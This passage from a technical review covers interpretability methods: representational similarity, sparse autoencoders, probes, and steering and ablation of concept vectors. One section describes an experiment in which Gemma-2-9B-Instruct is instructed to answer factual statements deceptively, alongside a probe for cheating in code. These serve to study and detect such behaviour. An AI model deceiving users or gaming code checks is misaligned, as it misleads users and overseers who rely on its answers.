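For every pair of models, agreement was higher in the first half of the layers than in the second. This is the reverse of what He and colleagues found between vision and language, but the results are compatible. Vision encoders all start from pixels, so they can learn to detect edges and textures first and specialise afterwards. An image and a caption share no such surface features, so a vision encoder and a language model can match only once both represent what the scene contains.

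Noise may account for some of the decline with depth. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran the clustering twice on the same activations, the two runs also agreed less in deeper layers, with scores levelling off at around 0.84 for most models.

At layer 6, DINO and the MAE had closely matching clusters for blurred patches and zebra stripes, but not for fountains and fog. By layer 11, DINO, the MAE and CLIP all kept kinds of dog near one another. The supervised classifier was less orderly, as expected if training on class labels pushes all classes equally far apart. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) kept this conclusion in the published version of the study.

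In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared 162 vision models using 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs at the second-to-last layer, then broke the table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might have high weights for animals and another for red things.

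To measure how widely each dimension recurs, they matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its matches, corrected for chance. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, well below the median of 0.84 for repeated runs on a single model.

People judged what the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension had in common. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a kind of object or another shared meaning, sometimes together with a shared appearance, while 78% of the least universal had no recognisable theme. The same pattern held at three earlier depths, and the share of dimensions with a meaning rose with depth.

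These results suggest that what vision models still share in late layers is mostly conceptual, even if they agree less there overall. But the dimensions specific to one model contribute about as much to its similarity table as the universal ones, so Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as far from complete.

The study also gives little support to the idea that scale drives convergence. A model's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its number of parameters (0.08) and its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Training on tasks that involve meaning, such as recognising objects, produced more universal dimensions than training on tasks such as removing noise from pictures.

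### Translating activations or matching concepts?

Another approach is to train sparse autoencoders on several models at once. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced the universal SAE in 2025. It encodes an activation from one vision model and learns to reconstruct the activations of all the models for the same image. Because the models share a dictionary, a universal SAE can show which latents are common to several independently trained models.

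Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that this aligns activations without necessarily aligning concepts. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the encoders for models A and B, $D_B$ the decoder for B, and $a$ and $b$ the two models' activations for the same input. Translation requires

$$D_B(E_A(a)) \approx b ,$$

so that the latents computed from A are enough to rebuild B's activation. Concept consistency requires

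$$E_A(a) \approx E_B(b) ,$$

so that the same latents are active in both models.

The two requirements are equivalent if different sets of latent activations always give different reconstructions. But an SAE's dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so different activations can give the same reconstruction. Suppose B's dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The encoder for A might activate the first two latents at strength 1, while the encoder for B activates only the third at 1.41. Both give the reconstruction $(1, 1)$, so translation is perfect, but the models have no active latent in common. For example, A might represent a brown dog as "brown" plus "dog", while B represents it as a single concept.

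Dhimoila and colleagues found in experiments that training for either property did not reliably produce the other. They also tried to align models with SAEs by matching only the overall distributions, without using information about which activations came from the same input. On real data, this failed to recover meaningful matches between individual inputs, but pairing as little as 1% of the data fixed the problem. People found it easier to pick out corresponding latents when the researchers' alignment score was high.

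The framework can't test the Platonic hypothesis because it assumes a version of it, namely that models recover the same underlying concepts from different kinds of data. Training the dictionaries together can also create agreement that separately trained SAEs would not have shown. Even so, the distinction between translating representations and sharing concepts clarifies the result of He and colleagues. A successful linear map from DINOv2 to a language model translates between their representations, but it doesn't show that the two models use the same set of concepts.

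### One dictionary for images and text

In a jointly trained model, image and text tokens pass through the same layers, so one ordinary SAE can cover both. Liao, Yang and Wei trained such SAEs at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026). They also trained a structured version that groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another, which encourages each latent to cover one whole region of an image instead of scattered patches.

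For each latent, language models summarised the image regions and the text that activated it most, then judged whether the two summaries were consistent. The last column for each SAE is the product of the other two, which is the share of all interpretable latents that had a consistent meaning in images and text.

| Layer | Ordinary: meaning in both | Of those, consistent | Share of all | Structured: meaning in both | Of those, consistent | Share of all |
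|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 55% | 32% | 18% |

Most latents that had a meaning in both images and text therefore meant different things in each. One responded to pug faces in images and to the word "umpire" in text. The judge's errors will have affected these figures, but the standard was lenient, since any consistency score above zero counted.

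Liao and colleagues emphasise that the structured SAE raises the consistency rate at every layer. But far fewer of its latents have a meaning in both images and text, so at three of the four layers a smaller share of all its latents is consistent. Consistency doesn't rise steadily from layer 5 to layer 20 in either SAE, even though Qwen learned from images and text together.

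## Does agreement between methods show that the model uses the concept?

Agreement between methods cannot by itself show that a model uses a concept. A difference of means, a linear probe and an SAE all describe the activations at one layer, and none of them depends on what later layers do with those activations. Suppose all three give the same "dog" vector at layer 20 of a 40-layer language model. If we replaced the last 20 layers with layers whose output did not depend on that vector, all three methods would still give the same result. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

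### Adding and removing a vector

There are two standard tests. Steering adds a multiple of the concept vector $v$ to the activation:

$$a' = a + \alpha v .$$

If adding a "dog" vector makes a model write about dogs, later layers must respond to the vector's direction. Ablation, which Henry used to compare layers, removes the part of the activation that lies along the vector to test whether the model's usual behaviour depends on that part.

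Let $M$ be a number that summarises the output, such as the log-odds of answering "True" rather than "False", and let $g$ be the gradient of $M$ with respect to the activation $a$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation, for small $\alpha$, changes $M$ by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$. Removing the activation's component along a unit vector $u$ changes $M$ by about $-(a \cdot u)(g \cdot u)$. Both effects depend on $g$, which comes from the later layers and is not used to compute any of the three concept vectors.

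Both steering and ablation can mislead. Steering with a large $\alpha$ can push activations far outside their normal range, where a change in output is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily works. Ablation can have no effect if a second copy of the information remains elsewhere in the model. Comparing the results with steering by random vectors of the same length helps with the problem of large $\alpha$, but doesn't help detect a second copy.

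In theory, the difference of means $d$ is the safest choice for steering. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof by Nora Belrose. Suppose a later layer computes a score $r \cdot a$ that predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Then $r \cdot d$ must be positive, so adding $d$ always raises the score, which is not guaranteed for any other direction.

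In the earlier example with two coordinates, $d$ was $(1, 0)$ and the best probe was $(1, -0.8)$. A later layer with $r = (1, 2)$ would classify about 57% of photos correctly. Adding $d$ raises its score by 1, but adding the probe's vector lowers it by 0.6, so the vector that best detects dogs would make this layer respond as though a dog were less likely. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and it assumes that a later layer reads the concept at all.

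### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope. The comparison used 72 texts that expressed each concept and 72 that did not.

They measured detection by AUROC on new texts. For steering, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, as in Scherbakov and colleagues' experiment. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

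| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. This fits the distinction between patterns and filters. Savietto and colleagues likewise found that class averages changed a vision-language model's colour reports far more often than near-perfect probes did.

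Using labelled texts to choose an SAE latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. A latent can therefore detect a concept well even if its decoder direction doesn't make the model express that concept.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. In the training texts, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones, so a vector computed from them may partly encode differences between the two models' writing. Both the difference of means and the probe would pick up these differences, which would make their vectors more alike for a reason unrelated to the concept.

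### Do better latents rescue SAEs?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions of the latents probably explain part of the SAEs' weak performance, and later work supports this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents in Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched each latent to the tag whose posts activated it most selectively, dropped latents that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

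At several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored about 0.6 there on Gemma-2-9B, well above the difference of means. Prompting did better than the latents. Removing the filter that selected latents by their effect on the output lowered the SAE scores only modestly, so matching latents to human labels accounted for much of the improvement.

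But the comparison with LoRA used different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only common tags with a closely matching latent, such as "baseball", and prompting scored higher on these concepts too. Their study shows that some latents steer well, but not that SAEs steer better than differences of means, which they did not compute for these concepts.

Two other studies selected latents by their effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose latents that changed a model's confidence in its next token, which raised average steering scores in all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge which latents would steer well, using evidence about both what activated them and how they changed the output. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the filtered latents scored about 0.17 when averaged over stricter and looser versions of the filter, 23% higher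 than the unfiltered average of 0.140. This is close to the 0.178 that the difference of means scored at the same layer in AxBench without discarding any concepts.

Preliminary experiments posted online in 2026 suggest that language models respond differently to mean differences and SAE decoder directions. In three models, researchers turned an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the output. Mean differences, such as the one between English and Mandarin prompts, had a large effect at much smaller angles than SAE decoder directions, which behaved much like random directions. However, the researchers chose SAE latents that were active on the prompts rather than latents that matched the contrast, so the experiments don't compare two vectors for the same concept.

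### Which latents carry a probe's effect?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents most similar to a probe are the ones that affect behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

Their probe was a direction at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They found it by predicting activations from labels, so it is a pattern, which is closer to a difference of means than to a logistic probe. They rejected a logistic probe because its results depended too much on regularisation. Only about 4 of its 30 most important latents were the same with no penalty as with the strongest penalty they tried.

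They ranked an SAE's 16,384 latents in two ways. One ranking used the size of $w \cdot v_j$, the dot product of the probe's vector and the latent's decoder direction. The other used the average size of $g \cdot v_j$, which measures how much a small change in the latent's activation would change the log-odds of answering "True".

The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is small but well above chance, since two random rankings would share about 0.6 of their top 100 on average.

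The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers changed.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour. But the latents most aligned with it account for only about a third of that effect. The first row uses a learned selection that also considers how active each latent is, and only 3 of the latents it selects are also in the most aligned set.

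The decoder equation for the difference of means helps explain this, because a latent's contribution depends on its activation as well as its direction. A latent that points almost exactly along the probe but is rarely active contributes little, and removing it changes little. This is another reason not to choose a latent by its cosine similarity with a supervised vector.

The experiment is weaker evidence about deception than its setting suggests, because the 16 latents that ranked high on both lists seem to push the model towards "True" whether or not that is the correct answer. In one sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any intervention. Removing the latents changed 86 of those answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

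The main results also come from one model, one layer and one SAE. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for cheating in computer code, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the relevant latents changed many of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones. Researchers therefore need to check that an SAE retains the information the probe uses before using the SAE to explain the probe.

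### A stable concept geometry in the wrong heads

RSA can also identify parts of a model that represent a concept well but contribute little to the task. Opiełka and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B), using seven relations between words, such as antonyms, cause and effect, and singular and plural. Each prompt contained a few example pairs for one relation, then a new word whose pair the model had to give. The prompts had three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice in English.

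Each attention layer has several heads, which move information between tokens separately. For each head, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. The head's RSA score is Spearman's correlation between those similarities and a table with 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for other pairs. A high score means the head groups antonym prompts together even when their formats differ.

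The scores need an unusual scale. There were 1,050 prompts, and a share $p = 0.142$ of all pairs had the same relation. Because the table contains only zeros and ones, even a head that separated the relations perfectly could score at most

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)} = 0.60 .$$

When prompts are grouped by question type (open-ended or multiple choice), the corresponding maximum is 0.86, so equal scores for relation and question type would not mean that a head represents both equally well.

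The researchers used activation patching to find the heads that drive the task. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the model could no longer infer the relation, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head has a large effect if this replacement makes the right answer much more probable. Summing the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives a function vector, while summing the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA scores gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector, or more specifically an RSA vector.

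The two sets of heads lie at similar depths but are mostly different. The top 10 lists share no heads in three of the models and one head in Llama 3.1 8B. The lists overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 lists share 28 heads, whereas two random selections of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about 10.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The attention heads with the largest effect on the task therefore represent something closer to "antonym in a multiple-choice question" than to "antonym" in general. RSA vectors also depended on the prompt format, but less so.

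In the steering test, each prompt mixed examples of one relation with examples of translation into French. The models tended to continue translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the other relation. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to complete "salty", and without steering it gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows the largest change for each vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | RSA vector |
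|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Across relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while RSA vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. RSA vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that is already present but not to introduce one.

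RSA heads may still have a causal role, because patching one head at a time can miss heads that back each other up. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the RSA heads might be such heads. But when they patched outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B, none of the five heads with the highest RSA scores was ever among the five most effective. So a representation that keeps the same concept geometry across formats is not necessarily the one the model mainly relies on for its answer.

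### Where does steering work best?

A layer where a concept is easy to detect may be a poor place to steer the model with it. In AxBench, the difference of means detected concepts about equally well at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B (0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178. Between layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, its detection score fell slightly, from 0.955 to 0.921, while its steering score fell by about half, from 0.322 to 0.158. This may be because fewer layers remain after a late intervention to turn the change into a coherent answer.

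Deng and colleagues looked for the layer where steering works best in six models that accept both images and text. For each concept, they used 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and computed the difference between the mean activations at the last token. They then added this vector at one layer of the language model at a time and compared the model's description of a new image with the name of the concept.

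In Gemma 3, the best depth depended on the type of concept:

- Objects such as "cat" had two common best depths, which in the 4B model were layer 19 and the last layer.
- Visual styles such as "oil painting" had no clear best depth.
- Emotions worked best in the middle layers.
- Abstract concepts such as "justice" worked best in the late layers.

The pattern differed between model families. Emotions were easiest to steer, with an average peak success rate of 75%, compared with 59% for objects and about 25% for styles and abstract concepts.

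These depths don't follow the order in which concepts become readable in vision encoders, and there is no reason to expect them to, because the language model receives images that an encoder has already processed. The result for emotions fits the text-only evidence better. Sofroniew and colleagues found a stable geometry of emotions from the early-middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and Scherbakov and colleagues could steer many concepts from the middle layers of other models.

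The late peak for abstract concepts is harder to interpret. A vector added just before the output can directly raise the probability of the word "justice", and the score is higher for any description that resembles the concept's name. The late layers might therefore be the best place to make a model mention justice, even if it recognises justice in an image much earlier. The researchers also used different prompts, asking for a concise description when extracting object vectors but for the image's "deep meaning" when extracting abstract ones. Training probes on the same activations would show whether the layers where a concept is easiest to detect differ from those where steering works best.

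Deng and colleagues also subtracted object vectors, which made the models mention the objects less often, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. Yet the raw score, or logit, for the object's name rose sharply. They interpret this as the model compensating for the missing concept by attending more to the image. A simpler possibility is that all the logits rose together. Their measure is the exponential of the change in one word's logit, so if every word's logit rose by 15, the measure would exceed three million although no word had become more likely. Comparing probabilities instead would show whether any compensation took place.

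### What agreement rules out

Agreement between methods is evidence against errors that affect only one of them. A probe's direction may depend on correlated noise, and an SAE latent may depend on the random seed. If a latent chosen by its activations has a decoder direction that matches the difference of means far better than chance, neither problem is likely to explain the match, and the direction is probably a real feature of the activations. It may still represent something other than the concept if all the methods rely on the same flawed examples, such as images in which horses always stand in fields.

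Even vectors that agree closely can have different effects. Suppose the difference of means has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient $g$, so a small dose moves the output slightly in the intended direction. Another vector with a cosine of 0.95 to the difference of means could have a cosine of −0.22 with $g$, and a small dose of it would move the output the opposite way. A cosine of 0.1 with the gradient would not be unusually low in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers therefore need to test each vector separately, at the same layer and dose, even when the vectors look almost the same.
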